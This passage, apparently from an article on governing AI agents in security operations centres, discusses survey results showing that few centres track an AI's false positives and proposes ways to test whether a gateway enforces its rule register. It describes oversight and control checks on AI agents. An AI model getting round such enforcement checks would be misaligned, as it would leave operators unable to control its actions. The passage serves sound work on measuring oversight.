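A respondent who reports a strict policy may never have seen anybody test it. One person in Bromiley's survey described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." SANS recommends moving governance from policy documents into the controls staff use every day, but the survey doesn't measure how many organisations have done so.

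Its results on measurement suggest that many centres would struggle. Only 17 per cent of practitioners formally track the AI's false positive rate, and 25 per cent track the share of real threats it catches. A centre that doesn't record needless isolations can't tell when the agent has made a third one, so the trigger in the centre's register would never take effect.

Researchers could measure enforcement directly by choosing 20 rows from a centre's register and, for each one, sending the gateway a harmless test request that the row forbids. If the gateway allowed four of the requests, it would be failing to enforce a fifth of the rules tested. Zeltser suggests a simpler check, in which the register's owner regularly compares a sample of rows with the actual settings and records how long any mismatch lasts.

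Finding out whether rules reduce harm is harder. Centres that write them may also have more staff and better tools, so a lower rate of wrong isolations wouldn't show that the rules were responsible. Centres with good records may report more mistakes because they notice more of them. A provider with 200 customers could run a fairer test by introducing a new cap for 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing needless and late isolations in both groups over six months. None of the surveys or studies described here ran such a test.
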